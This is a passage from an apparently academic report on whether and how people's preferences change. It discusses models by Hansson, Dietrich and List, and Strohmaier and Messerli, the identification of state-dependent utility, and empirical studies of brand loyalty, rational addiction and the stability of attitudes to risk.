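Hansson requires the new state of mind to be as similar to the old one as possible. If we measure similarity by counting reversals, this requirement rules out the last row but leaves the first two tied. Hansson breaks such ties by specifying which alternatives the change has "loosened". If Hubert has grown tired of Thai food, Thai drops to the bottom and he still prefers Italian to Chinese. If he has discovered how much he likes Chinese food, Chinese rises to the top and he still prefers Thai to Italian.

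Grüne thinks that what set off a change in preference should not by itself determine which other preferences change. In his example, a Mr Myers ranks four newspapers *A*, *B*, *C*, *D*, but comes to prefer *D* to *B* after *B* hires a commentator who annoys him. Hansson's method moves *B* to the bottom. But suppose Myers preferred *B* to *C* for its international news, and *C* to *D* only because *C* is more amusing. If he cares more about news than amusement, Grüne thinks, he may keep the first preference and give up the second, which gives *A*, *D*, *B*, *C*. The problem with this result is that Myers reverses his ranking of *C* and *D* even though neither paper has changed.

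Grüne proposes that some preferences are more "entrenched" than others because the person has better reasons for them. This works better for Hubert, who has compared Thai with Italian more often than Italian with Chinese. He keeps his preference for Thai over Italian and ends up ranking Chinese first, Thai second and Italian third. If he had no such information, Grüne would have him suspend both older preferences rather than choose between them at random.

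Hubert's next change is a contraction. After some dishes of fish eyes and jellyfish, he is no longer sure that he prefers Chinese to Italian. He can't give up this preference alone, because it follows from his preferences for Chinese over Thai and for Thai over Italian. He gives up the less entrenched of those two, so his only remaining preference is for Thai over Italian, the one he had when he first came to town.

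Grüne-Yanoff has given several reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Revising them takes effort, people may have worked hard to form them, and making plans requires some stability. Strohmaier and Messerli note that these reasons make most sense if preferences are mental states. If a preference is only a summary of someone's choices, revising it takes no effort.

Hansson's model applies whatever caused the first change. Myers's newspaper got worse, and Hubert may just have learned how good the Chinese restaurant could be. A defender of fixed utility can therefore use the model for derived preferences. The model restricts how a person's values could change, but provides no evidence that they do.

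### Preferences from motivating properties

Dietrich and List try to explain where a new preference comes from. In their reason-based model, each alternative has various properties, but only some of these motivate the person at a given time. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. She likes *x* at least as much as *y* if the motivating properties of *x* rank at least as high as those of *y*. If *M* is the set of properties that currently motivate her, the condition is

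{properties in *M* that *x* has} ≥ {properties in *M* that *y* has},

where ≥ is the weighing relation. As Dietrich and List describe it, *M* can change from one situation to another, while the weighing relation stays the same.

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with a student called Paris, who is choosing a university course. Medicine has a great professor but not much mathematics, physics has a lot of mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. Her weighing relation puts the two properties together first, then a great professor alone, then mathematics alone, then nothing. Her ranking of the courses depends on what motivates her:

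| What motivates Paris | Her ranking of the courses |
|---|---|
| Professor and mathematics | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
| Professor only | Medicine, then physics and biology equally |
| Mathematics only | Physics, then medicine and biology equally |
| Neither | All three equally |

If Paris stops caring who teaches her, she moves from the first row to the third and prefers physics to medicine. She still knows that medicine has the better professor, so her beliefs have not changed.

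The model can also represent Ruth's reversal. At 20, she is motivated by living among people who argue about art and politics, which she does in *h* but not in *k*. At 40, she is motivated by quiet, which only *k* has. She knew at 20 that *k* was quiet, but this did not count in its favour. One weighing relation can generate both of her rankings, whereas no fixed utility function over complete histories could represent them both.

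Dietrich and List derive the model from two conditions. The first is that a person is indifferent between alternatives that have the same motivating properties. The second is that if further properties start to motivate her, her preference between two alternatives that have none of those properties stays the same. Dietrich and List prove that these conditions hold exactly when a single weighing relation generates all her rankings. The proof assumes that if two sets of properties can each motivate her, the properties they share can motivate her on their own.

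Because the weighing relation is fixed, the model rules out some preferences. Paris, for example, will never prefer biology to either of the other courses, whatever motivates her. But we also need a hypothesis about which situations make which properties motivating, because otherwise we could explain any switch between medicine and physics by saying that her motivation must have shifted. Dietrich and List point out that even a partial hypothesis helps. If no more than three properties can motivate someone at once, those properties can form at most 2³ = 8 combinations, so that person can never sort alternatives into more than eight levels.

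Strohmaier and Messerli object that a fixed weighing relation rules out too much. Suppose Paris dislikes mathematics, so that any set of properties including it ranks below having no properties at all, while a great professor ranks above having none. She can then never prefer physics to medicine, whatever motivates her. But people who dislike mathematics sometimes come to love it. Strohmaier and Messerli see no principle of rationality that forbids this, and think it would be bold to claim that a psychological law does. They conclude that the model describes one kind of preference change and that there must be others.

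### When an experience changes a preference

Strohmaier and Messerli imagine that Paris and another student, Doyle, prefer medicine to physics by the same amount. Both enrol in medicine and see a patient die early in the course. Doyle switches to physics, but Paris stays. By stipulation, neither learned anything relevant, since both already knew that patients die and had a good idea of how seeing a death would feel.

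Strohmaier and Messerli attribute the difference to the students' commitments. Commitment is their term for how hard a preference is to change, as distinct from how strong it is. A fickle lover may want someone desperately on Monday and not at all on Wednesday. Most people's preference for $1,010 in the bank over $1,000 is very weak, but reversing it might take conversion to a religion of poverty.

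In the model, each preference has a number for the person's commitment to it. An experience has two parts, the preferences it suggests and its intensity. The death suggests preferring physics to medicine, and its intensity is 7. Two rules then determine what happens:

- If the person's preferences change, she adopts the consistent ranking that fits what the experience suggests and gives up the smallest total commitment.
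- They change only if the intensity of the experience is greater than that total.

Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine to physics is 6. Suppose he also prefers both subjects to biology. He could move physics above medicine and leave biology last, which would mean giving up only the commitment of 6. Moving biology above medicine as well would mean giving up a further preference to which he is committed. The first rule therefore selects the order physics, medicine, biology. The experience rates 7, which is greater than 6, so Doyle adopts that order. Paris's commitment to medicine over physics is 8, so the same experience does not change her preferences.

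The totals matter more when one change forces another. Suppose Hubert's commitments are 2 for Thai over Chinese, 3 for Italian over Chinese and 5 for Thai over Italian. If a meal suggests preferring Chinese to Thai, the new ranking that gives up the least commitment is Chinese, Thai, Italian. It reverses the first two preferences, whose commitments total 5. A meal of intensity 4 therefore changes nothing, although it would be enough to overcome his preference for Thai over Chinese if that preference were not connected to the others. Hansson's model could not give this result, because it assumes that a change has taken place.

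How much the model explains depends on whether we can measure its quantities separately from the preference changes. If our only evidence that Doyle's commitment is below 7 and Paris's is above it is that he switched and she didn't, we have only described what happened. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest using how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is as a rough measure of its intensity, but admit that intensity will be hard to measure independently of preference change. With such a measure, we could test the model: if the death did not change Paris's mind, a milder experience that suggests the same thing should not change it either, as long as her commitments have stayed the same.

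The model also needs a single scale that measures both commitments and intensities and is the same for different people. Otherwise, we could not say that Doyle and Paris had the same experience or that it outweighed his commitment. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a version with only high, medium and low levels, but this version still has to compare an experience with a commitment.

They leave open what commitments are. A commitment might be a separate mental state that protects a preference, as packing protects a plate, or just the preference's own resistance to change, like the plate's sturdiness. In the second case, saying that Paris stayed because of her greater commitment is a little like saying that a plate survived the journey because it was hard to break. That can be true and useful, but we would still want to know why her preference was so resistant to change.

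Strohmaier and Messerli also leave open how commitments change. Unless an experience that falls short can lower Paris's commitment, she could see any number of patients die, each death with an intensity of 7, and never waver. Small experiences do add up in the model that Dietrich (2012), in *Modelling change in individual characteristics*, calls linear. A person's taste for something has a level *s* and a strength *x*, which measures how well it resists change. An experience pulls her taste towards a level *r* with strength *y*. Her new level is

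(*xs* + *yr*) / (*x* + *y*),

and her new strength is *x* + *y*. Suppose Ruth's liking for quiet is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a strength of 8, and each summer in a village pulls it towards 10 with a strength of 1. One summer raises it to (16 + 10) / 9, or about 2.9. Eight summers raise it to (16 + 80) / 16 = 6. Each summer has less effect than the one before, since her strength is growing, and it makes no difference in what order she has her experiences.

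### A deeper function that stays the same

A defender of fixed utility has a good reply to the reason-based model. Paris's ranking of the courses changes but her weighing relation does not, so perhaps the weighing relation represents what she wants, and her utility has stayed fixed at that deeper level. Strohmaier and Messerli largely agree. They regard the weighing relation as a kind of preference and conclude that the model does not describe truly fundamental change. Dietrich and List also allow this reading, and think psychology may have to decide between it and their own.

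Even on this reading, Paris has done more than learn something, because what motivates her is not a belief. If she stops caring who teaches her, she makes no factual mistake that evidence could correct. She also evaluates the same fully described courses differently at two times, which is the test for a change of utility. So the reason-based model conflicts with the view that only beliefs change, even if something deeper stays fixed.

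A further question is whether the deeper function represents what Paris wants. In a version of the model with numerical dimensions, Dietrich and List give conditions under which utility is the sum of the fixed values of whichever dimensions currently motivate the person. If a great professor has a value of 3 for Paris and mathematics has a value of 2, medicine has a utility of 3 and physics 2 while both properties motivate her. When only mathematics motivates her, the utility of medicine drops to 0. A defender of unchanging utility can say that she really prefers medicine all along, by 3 to 2, and has lost sight of one of its advantages.

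This could be right. If we remind her of the professor, she may say that she had overlooked him and go back to medicine. But she may also say that she remembers him and no longer cares who teaches her. Dietrich and List mean to include cases of this second kind, such as a voter who has always known where the parties stand on religion and only later starts to care. In such a case, it may still be true that a great professor would count for Paris if he motivated her. But it doesn't follow that he counts for her now, just as a non-smoker may be disposed to crave cigarettes if she took up smoking without wanting one now.

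The weighing relation may also fail to determine a utility function. Suppose quiet and arguments about politics never motivate Ruth at the same time. Her weighing relation must then rank each above having neither, but it need not rank them against each other, because none of her preferences depends on that comparison. We could assign a number to each, but any positive numbers would fit equally well, and nothing about Ruth would make one choice correct.

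It can even be circular. Imagine a traveller choosing between three holidays, one cheap, one warm and one quiet, who can be motivated by at most two of these properties at once:

| What motivates her | Her ranking of the holidays |
|---|---|
| Price and warmth | Cheap, warm, quiet |
| Warmth and quiet | Warm, quiet, cheap |
| Price and quiet | Quiet, cheap, warm |

Each ranking is consistent, and one weighing relation generates all three. But in that relation, price outweighs warmth, warmth outweighs quiet, and quiet outweighs price. No utility function can represent this cycle, so the relation is stable but is not a fixed utility function. Dietrich and List accept that it need not be complete or transitive, as long as it gives the person a consistent ranking for each set of properties that may motivate her.

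The defender can reply to other models in the same way. Any law that determines a person's new preferences from her old ones and her experiences can be written as a fixed function. Doyle's function would specify that he ranks medicine above physics until an experience with an intensity greater than 6 suggests otherwise. If commitments can change, the function would include whatever changes them.

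But a fixed function that describes how a person's preferences change does not usually describe what the person wants. Preferences can change under a fixed function, just as a pendulum's position changes under a fixed law. Doyle may not want to prefer physics after a terrible day on the ward, and he might have tried to prevent it if he had been warned. The function describes how his preferences respond to events, but not what he thinks of those responses. This applies Broome's distinction between a cause of preference and an object of preference to experiences instead of age.

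Dietrich designed his framework so that economists could either include a person's changing taste in a stable utility function over whole histories, as Becker did, or let her preferences among those histories depend on her taste at the time. The formula for how the taste changes is the same in both cases. It predicts that eight summers in a village would raise Ruth's liking for quiet from 2 to 6. Ruth refuses to go because she is afraid of becoming fond of the country, but the prediction would be the same if she hoped to become fond of it.

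## What evidence can tell the positions apart

Ruth's move to the country fits all four positions, and so do most changes in what people buy or bet on. To choose between the positions, a researcher has to separate what someone believes from how much she values things, which the mathematics of expected utility makes hard.

### One ratio, many explanations

Suppose someone bets small sums on tomorrow's weather. Last month she was willing to swap $1 payable if it rains for $1 payable if it stays dry, or the reverse, so she gave money in rain and money in dry weather equal weight. This month she will give up as much as $1.50 payable if it stays dry to get $1 payable if it rains, so she now gives money in rain 1.5 times the weight of money in dry weather.

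If a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather, her probability of rain has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, since 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. But perhaps her probability is still 0.5, and money in rain has become worth half as much again to her. Her bets reveal only the ratio

[*P*(rain) × *v*(rain)] / [*P*(dry) × *v*(dry)],

where *v* is the value of an extra dollar. Infinitely many combinations make this ratio 1.5, including these:

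| Probability of rain | Value of a dollar in rain, if a dollar in dry weather is worth 1 | Ratio of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.5 |

In the last row, money is now worth half as much to her if it rains, but she has become so much more confident of rain that she bets more heavily on it.

Utility is state-dependent if the value of a prize depends on the state in which the agent receives it. The economist Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general form of the problem. Take an agent with probabilities *μ*(*s*) and a utility function *u*ₛ for each state *s*. Choose any other probabilities *m*(*s*), as long as none is zero, and multiply her utility in each state by *μ*(*s*)/*m*(*s*). Then

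*m*(*s*) × [*μ*(*s*)/*m*(*s*)] × *u*ₛ = *μ*(*s*) × *u*ₛ.

The new probabilities and utilities give every act the same expected utility as the old ones, so they imply the same choices. Even a complete record of how the agent would choose between acts could not show which pair she has.

The problem arises with large stakes too. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), Tsakas imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money matters equally to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she would value it three times as much then, her indifference implies only a 75 per cent chance of recovery.

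Savage's axioms ensure that some utility function that ignores the state will fit the agent's choices, but functions that depend on the state fit equally well. The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage, who replied that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Some kinds of state-dependence can be detected from choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers a Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks the chances are even. Suppose that if she died he would become more cautious, so that a sum *x* would be worth √*x* to him instead of *x*. He can bet either that the operation fails or on some event with a probability of 0.1 that can only happen if it succeeds. With a prize of 100, the second bet is better, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of 9, the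 first is better, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. If prizes had the same value to him in every state, he would bet on the more likely event whatever the prize, so his bets are inconsistent with that assumption.

Suppose a man bets on whether an operation will save his wife, and he believes it has a 1/2 chance of success. If she died, he would be downhearted and would get half as much out of any sum of money. He therefore gives money a weight of 0.5 if the operation succeeds and 0.25 if it fails. His bets are consistent, and an analyst who assumes that money always matters equally to him will conclude that he gives the operation a 2/3 chance of success. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the man's choices between bets, because only the scale of his utility depends on the outcome.

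The weather bettor raises the same problem across time. Anyone who thinks that only beliefs change will favour the first row of the table, while the second row suits the other three positions. Perhaps the bettor's roof has started to leak, and money is now more useful to her on a wet day because it helps her deal with the flooding. Stigler and Becker would call this a change in her circumstances. On the view that outcomes are fully described, a dollar on a wet day is a different outcome when her roof leaks than when it is sound. Her utility has changed only if nothing of this kind has happened and she has come to care more about having money when it rains.

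### Further data that would help

One way to find out is to ask the bettor how likely she thinks rain is. If she says 0.5, the second row looks right. But economists often prefer bets, because bets show the beliefs people are ready to act on. People may also misreport the source of a change. Jacobs describes research suggesting that someone who gains experience without noticing it may not be able to tell whether she has new information or new preferences. And someone who likes to think of herself as consistent may blame her circumstances when her preferences have changed.

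Once it is raining, the bettor's choices can show whether she ranks things differently in rain, for example by preferring a cinema ticket to a picnic, but not how much wet-weather dollars are worth to her compared with dry-weather ones. She prefers $20 to $10 whether a wet-weather dollar is worth 1 or 1.5 dry-weather dollars. Comparing the two requires a trade between known states. Suppose everyone agrees that Monday will be wet and Tuesday dry, and she can trade spending vouchers that are each valid on only one of those days. If she gives up $1.50 for Tuesday to get $1 for Monday, her probability of rain cannot be the reason. This test assumes that the day of the week doesn't matter to her and that the value she places on one day's voucher doesn't depend on the other's.

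We could also ask her to imagine having other beliefs. *State-Dependent Utilities* proposes hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment, such as drawing a ball from an urn, determines both the prize and the state. If one ball means "rain and $100" and another "dry and $150", the urn fixes the probabilities, so her choices between urns reveal only how she values the combinations. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two theories that use extra preferences to recover beliefs, but only one guarantees a unique answer. The other depends on an auxiliary probability that the theorist picks arbitrarily.

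Tsakas proposes a method that uses only ordinary bets. It requires a "proxy", a further fact that is correlated with the state but does not matter to the agent once she knows the state. For the paralysed man, the proxy is whether he receives an experimental drug or a placebo in a trial. For the weather, a coin toss could decide whether a plane seeds the clouds tonight. The bettor knows that the coin decides this, but not how it landed.

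- We offer her bets on the coin that count only if it rains. Everything she can win or lose is then in wet-weather dollars, so their value cancels out. Suppose her bets show that, given rain, she thinks the plane flew with a probability of 0.6.
- Similar bets that count only in dry weather show that, given dry weather, she thinks it flew with a probability of 0.2.
- The overall probability that it flew is 0.5. If *q* is her overall probability of rain, 0.5 = 0.6*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.75.
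- Her probability of rain without seeding is therefore (0.4 × 0.75) / 0.5 = 0.6.

This is the probability in the first row of the table, so a change of belief fully explains the change in her bets. The calculation fails if she cares about the seeding itself, perhaps because she thinks the chemicals harm her garden.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices, so someone who thinks preferences only summarise choices can't accept one. Tsakas's method uses only choices as data, but it assumes that the bettor has no stake in the proxy. That assumption is easier to believe than the one it replaces. Tsakas also assumes that people have actual beliefs. A strict behaviourist doesn't assume this, and so sees no difference between the rows of the table that the extra data could reveal.

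The fable of the fox and the grapes presents the same puzzle. After failing to reach the grapes, the fox may have come to believe they are sour, or he may have stopped wanting grapes. *Three analyses of sour grapes* compares three models of such cases and discusses how hard it is to relate decisions made in different situations. The fox first chose when he thought he could reach the grapes and then chose again when he knew he couldn't, so comparing the two choices requires an assumption about what stayed the same.

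### People who move and keep buying the old brand

Most empirical work on changing preferences uses data that people produce for other reasons, such as shopping records. People in different regions often buy different brands of the same product. This could be because shops stock and price the brands differently, or because people grew up with different brands. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) separated these explanations by combining purchase records for packaged goods with information about where the buyers had lived.

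Suppose a coffee drinker moves from a region where brand A dominates to one where brand B does. She now sees the same shelves, prices and advertisements as her new neighbours. If only present conditions mattered, she would buy what they buy, so if she buys more of brand A than they do, her past must be part of the reason. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that past experience has a highly persistent effect, and attributed 40 per cent of the geographic variation in market shares to brand preferences. People aren't assigned to regions at random, so movers may differ from their neighbours in other ways, but few people can have moved because of which coffee brands were popular in a region.

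These results count against any theory in which demand depends only on present prices, incomes and availability. Stigler and Becker's theory also includes past consumption, so they can say that years of drinking brand A built up consumption capital that makes each cup more enjoyable. If outcomes include a person's history, a cup of brand A after a childhood of drinking it is a different outcome from a first cup, and a fixed utility function can rank it higher.

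This behavior is harder to explain if only beliefs change. A mover might stay with brand A because she knows it is good and has never tried brand B. But a jar of coffee is cheap and quick to try, so she should not remain ignorant of brand B's taste for years. She might expect too little difference between the brands to bother trying brand B. That would explain why she keeps buying brand A when both brands cost the same, but not why she would pay noticeably more for it.

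The view that utility changes fits the study's results, since people may come to like what they are used to. However, the study measured preferences through purchases, and describing an outcome only as "a jar of brand A" leaves out the details that the other positions would include. The people in the study also may not have changed their minds about anything. A mover who still buys her childhood brand may have always preferred it, and her neighbours may have their own preferences because they grew up elsewhere.

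### Why milk looked addictive

The main statistical test of Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction explains how much people consume today by how much they consumed in the last period and how much they will consume in the next. In a simple version, which Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the milk addiction paradox*, describe, the equation is

*c*(*t*) = *α*₀ + *α*₂*c*(*t* − 1) + *α*₃*p*(*t*) + *α*₄*c*(*t* + 1),

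where *c* is consumption and *p* is the price. If *α*₂ is positive, past consumption increases present consumption, as it does with an addictive good. If *α*₄ is positive, economists take this as a sign that people are looking ahead, because someone who plans to smoke more next year has more reason to smoke now.

Auld and Grootendorst, in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the standard test to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared to be rationally addictive. According to Dragone and Raggi, milk appeared even more addictive than cigarettes in the Canadian data. These results are implausible, so the test must be detecting something other than addiction.

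Consumption may appear to fit the theory of rational addiction because it tends to change slowly. Suppose milk consumption depends on the number of children in the country, not on addiction or foresight. Leaving prices aside, let each year's deviation from the average be 0.9 times the previous year's plus a random shock. A year of high consumption then usually falls between two others. If we predict this year's deviation from those of the years before and after, the best coefficient for each is 0.9 / (1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5. Both are positive, as the theory requires, even though parents didn't consider next year's consumption when they bought this year's milk. Under the theory, the coefficient on next year's consumption (*α*₄) divided by the coefficient on last year's (*α*₂) also equals the factor by which people discount the next period. Here the ratio is 1, so milk drinkers would appear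 to be addicts who don't discount the future at all.

Auld and Grootendorst used simulations to show that such false results are likely when demand has even a small influence on prices, or when consumption is strongly correlated from one period to the next. They concluded that researchers often cannot use data on consumption over time to distinguish rational addiction from this kind of persistence.

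Dragone and Raggi think the equation is at fault. An optimal plan must satisfy it, but so do infinitely many other consumption paths, all of which eventually diverge. They instead use an equation for the optimal path alone. It omits future consumption, and they test for foresight by checking whether future prices affect present consumption. They first tried this test on simulated consumers who had persistent habits but no foresight, and the results correctly showed no rational addiction. Then they applied it to the same Canadian data. Milk, eggs and oranges no longer appeared addictive, but cigarettes did.

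The result for cigarettes is evidence against the idea that smokers are entirely myopic, but not against any of the four positions, since foresight is compatible with changing tastes and with learning. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi modified the theory to allow for smokers who plan to quit and then change their minds when the time comes. These smokers also respond to a tax that the government has announced for next year. Dragone and Raggi note that the equations for the two kinds of smoker have the same form, so there is no sharp test to tell a smoker who keeps to her plan from one whose ranking of the options reverses.

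### Changing people's opportunities at random

An experiment can avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides whose circumstances change. In *Searching for preference stability in a state dependent world*, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) used a randomised programme that changed participants' opportunities to earn income. They surveyed participants before and after the programme and measured their competitiveness, confidence and attitudes to risk. Once they took the change in opportunities into account, these measures appeared to be stable. In a 2014 working paper, they presented the study as a test of Stigler and Becker's framework. They found that competitiveness and attitudes to risk fit the theory, but confidence seemed to depend on past experiences.

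Random assignment makes it unlikely that the participants who got new opportunities already differed from the others. The findings are therefore evidence against the idea that attitudes to risk and competition drift much when circumstances stay the same, at least over the period of the study. They support Stigler and Becker to that extent.

But random assignment cannot show how a programme affects people. Suppose participants who could earn more became more willing to take risks. A follower of Stigler and Becker would say that they can now afford to lose, while someone who thinks utility changes would say that better prospects made them bolder. To "take the change in opportunities into account" is to adopt the first description. One test would be to take the new opportunities away. If the participants return to their old choices as soon as their finances return to what they were, circumstances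 are the better explanation. If they keep taking risks they can no longer afford, it looks more as if the programme changed their utility.

The result for confidence makes it harder to count confidence as a preference. How confident someone is depends largely on how well she expects to do, which is a belief. So if confidence depends on past experience, that is what we would expect on the view that only beliefs change.

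### Noise and change in attitudes to risk

Attitudes to risk matter here because, in expected utility theory, they are part of the utility function. If someone used to prefer $50 for certain to an even chance of $100 and now prefers the gamble, her utility for money seems to have changed, like that of the traveller who came to prefer a coin toss over Bangkok. When researchers give people such tests years apart, many answer differently the second time. But some would have done so even if retested the same day, so a different answer may not reflect a change in utility.

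In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 33 long-running surveys, with 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. For some measures, people reported how willing they were to take risks or how often they did risky things such as drinking. For others, they chose between gambles or played a game with money at stake. The researchers used a model to separate random error from lasting differences between people and from gradual change in those differences.

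A measure's reliability is the share of the variation between people that isn't random error. Reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reports of how often people took them, and 0.25 for gambles and games. Among the reports, it ranged from 0.18 for ethical matters to 0.91 for smoking.

If nobody changes, the correlation between two rounds of a test equals the test's reliability. If people do change, the observed correlation is the reliability multiplied by the correlation between their true attitudes at the two times. To use invented numbers, suppose that over five years the answers to a questionnaire correlate at 0.4 and the choices in a gambling task correlate at 0.2. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6 and the task has one of 0.25, the true attitudes correlate at 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, on the questionnaire and at 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 on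 the task. The task's observed correlation is lower because the task is noisier, even though the attitudes it measures changed less.

Errors can also push results in one direction. Suppose a test offers the same gamble against ten different sure amounts, and someone takes the gamble eight times when she pays attention. If she is tired and answers at random, she will take it about five times and appear to have become more cautious. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* found that such errors can explain an apparent link between lower cognitive ability and risk aversion. It warns that a drop in people's attention or motivation may be mistaken for a change in their preferences.

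After setting aside random error, Bagaïni and colleagues found some change and a good deal of long-term stability in all three kinds of measure. Correlations fell substantially as the time between tests increased. Answers about willingness to take risks were most stable in middle age, so Ruth's years between 20 and 40 include a period when people change comparatively fast.

This is evidence against the view that people's attitudes to risk never change, if we describe outcomes only by sums of money. If we describe outcomes more fully, those attitudes may not have changed, because someone with a mortgage and two children has reasons to avoid a loss that she did not have at 20. Learning could also explain the change, since a person may drink less because she has found out what drinking does. Lottery tasks that state the odds leave less room for beliefs, so they would be the best evidence against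 the view that only beliefs change, but they are the noisiest. Correlations can also miss a change, because they measure whether people keep their places relative to one another and would be the same if everyone became more cautious by the same amount.

The tests may not all measure the same thing. The average correlation between different measures was only 0.17, and low reliability explained very little of the disagreement. If willingness to gamble and willingness to smoke are largely separate attitudes, one may be stable while the other changes.

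Jacobs points out the more general difficulty that we can't test whether preferences are stable separately from whether people are rational. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded B, and later buys B when she could have afforded A. Either her ranking has changed or she chose badly at least once. Records of what people buy over the years rarely contain such pairs, but this may be because incomes mostly rose, so people could not have afforded the later baskets earlier. Laboratory experiments have found many such pairs. Tastes are unlikely to change much within an experiment, so error is the more natural explanation there, but over twenty years the cause could be either error or a change in tastes.

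### What a decisive observation would look like

None of these studies asked people to make a binding choice about their later lives and then to face the same choice again. Suppose that a foundation will pay for Ruth's home from 40 on. At 20 she chooses between *h*, the history in which she has country tastes and lives in the city, and *k*, the history in which she has country tastes and lives in the country. At 40, if she has those tastes, she chooses between *h* and *k* again. A coin toss then decides which choice counts. She knows this from the start, so both histories include the same procedure. If she chooses *h* at 20 and *k* at 40, she has reversed her ranking of two histories that the researcher described to her in the same words both times.

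The reversal might still be an error, so the researcher should ask her several times at each age and offer her a small payment to switch. If she sticks to her answer, error is a poor explanation. The researcher should also ask her at 20 what she expects to choose at 40. If she is certain that she will choose *k* whatever she learns, the averaging argument rules out learning as the explanation, provided she revises her beliefs by conditioning. If she is less certain, the researcher can remind her at 40 of the facts and arguments that impressed her at 20. If she then returns to *h*, that suggests she had forgotten or overlooked something.

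To test Stigler and Becker's explanation, a researcher could offer a 20-year-old woman summers in a village, which might make her fond of the country, and pay her generously for her time in case they bore her. If she refuses even though the summers would not make her worse at city life, she is not treating a fondness for the country as useful capital.

Someone who holds that utility is fixed because outcomes are fully described can allow this experiment to count as evidence only if they list, before Ruth turns 40, everything that belongs in *h* and *k*. The list can include her tastes, her earlier hopes and the regret she may feel. If it is complete by her own account at both ages and she still reverses her choice, no fixed function over those histories fits her choices. A defender who accepts Broome's rule for dividing outcomes also has to accept this result.

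Without such a list, a fixed function could fit whatever Ruth did at 40. Those who think utility changes should likewise say in advance which experiences would alter her ranking and in which direction. If they predict that eight summers in a village will make her choose *k*, and she still chooses *h* after the eighth, their prediction has failed.

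## What it is to revise a plan

Ruth might plan at 20 to stay in the city for good, then move to the country at 40. Such a departure from a plan is evidence that the person's utility has changed only if the plan did not already allow for it and nothing the person has learned since explains it.

### Carrying out a plan, revising it and abandoning it

The walker who is waiting for the forecast can decide now what to do after each report. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 6 whatever she hears, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 9 after a good forecast and 4 after a bad one. Her best plan is to take the umbrella only if the forecast is bad. She thinks a bad forecast has a probability of 0.4, so this plan has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.8. Leaving the umbrella at home whatever the forecast has an expected utility of 7.

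Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that a plan specifies what the agent will do at each later choice, depending on which chance events have happened by then. Game theorists call this a strategy. Someone with a complete strategy for chess would have a reply ready for every position and never need to think during a game. In the same way, the walker who picks up her umbrella after hearing a bad forecast is carrying out the plan she already had rather than revising it.

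Few real plans are so complete. Suppose a friend phones to offer the walker a lift, a possibility she had never considered. Her plan doesn't cover this, so she has to revise it, but her liking for comfort can stay the same. Suppose instead that the forecast is bad and nobody phones, but she leaves the umbrella behind because she would now rather get wet. In this case she has abandoned her plan because her ranking of the outcomes has reversed.

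By the averaging argument, a walker with a fixed utility function who revises her beliefs by conditioning never has a reason to abandon the best plan when she learns something she foresaw. So if someone does abandon such a plan, perhaps she made a mistake, her beliefs changed in some way other than conditioning, her utility changed, or she does not maximise expected utility.

Many people fail to maximise expected utility in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Lotito describes how Howard Raiffa turned it into a choice in two stages. Someone has an 11 per cent chance of getting to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with a probability of 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If she does not get to choose, she receives $1 million in one version of the problem and nothing in the other. At the start, most people prefer the certain million in the first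 version and the gamble in the second. But anyone who gets to choose has the same two options in both versions. If she would then pick the same option both times, she has to abandon one of her plans, even though she has learned only what she foresaw and values money as much as before.

According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time, by procrastinating or departing from their plans about risk. This usage is broader than this report's, because it includes the person in Raiffa's example, who may value every sum of money the same at both times.

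### When delay alone reverses a ranking

Procrastination is harder to classify. Suppose Clara counts every future reward at half its size, however long she has to wait for it. She can have either 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 11:

| Day on which she evaluates them | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 11 | Clara prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5 | 7.5 | The 15 |
| Day 9 | 5 | 7.5 | The 15 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 7.5 | The 10 |

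Through day 9 both rewards are in the future, so she halves both and plans to wait for the 15. On day 10 the 10 is available immediately, so she halves only the 15 and takes the 10. Her plan has changed even though she has learned nothing new and has followed the same rule every day.

Experiments suggest that people and other animals often reverse their preferences like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the typical pattern with two curves that show how much each reward is worth as its date approaches. The larger, later reward is worth more while both are far off, but the value of the smaller, earlier one rises steeply when it is close, and the curves cross. Someone who means to save for retirement may therefore prefer a small indulgence each time she could contribute, and never save at all.

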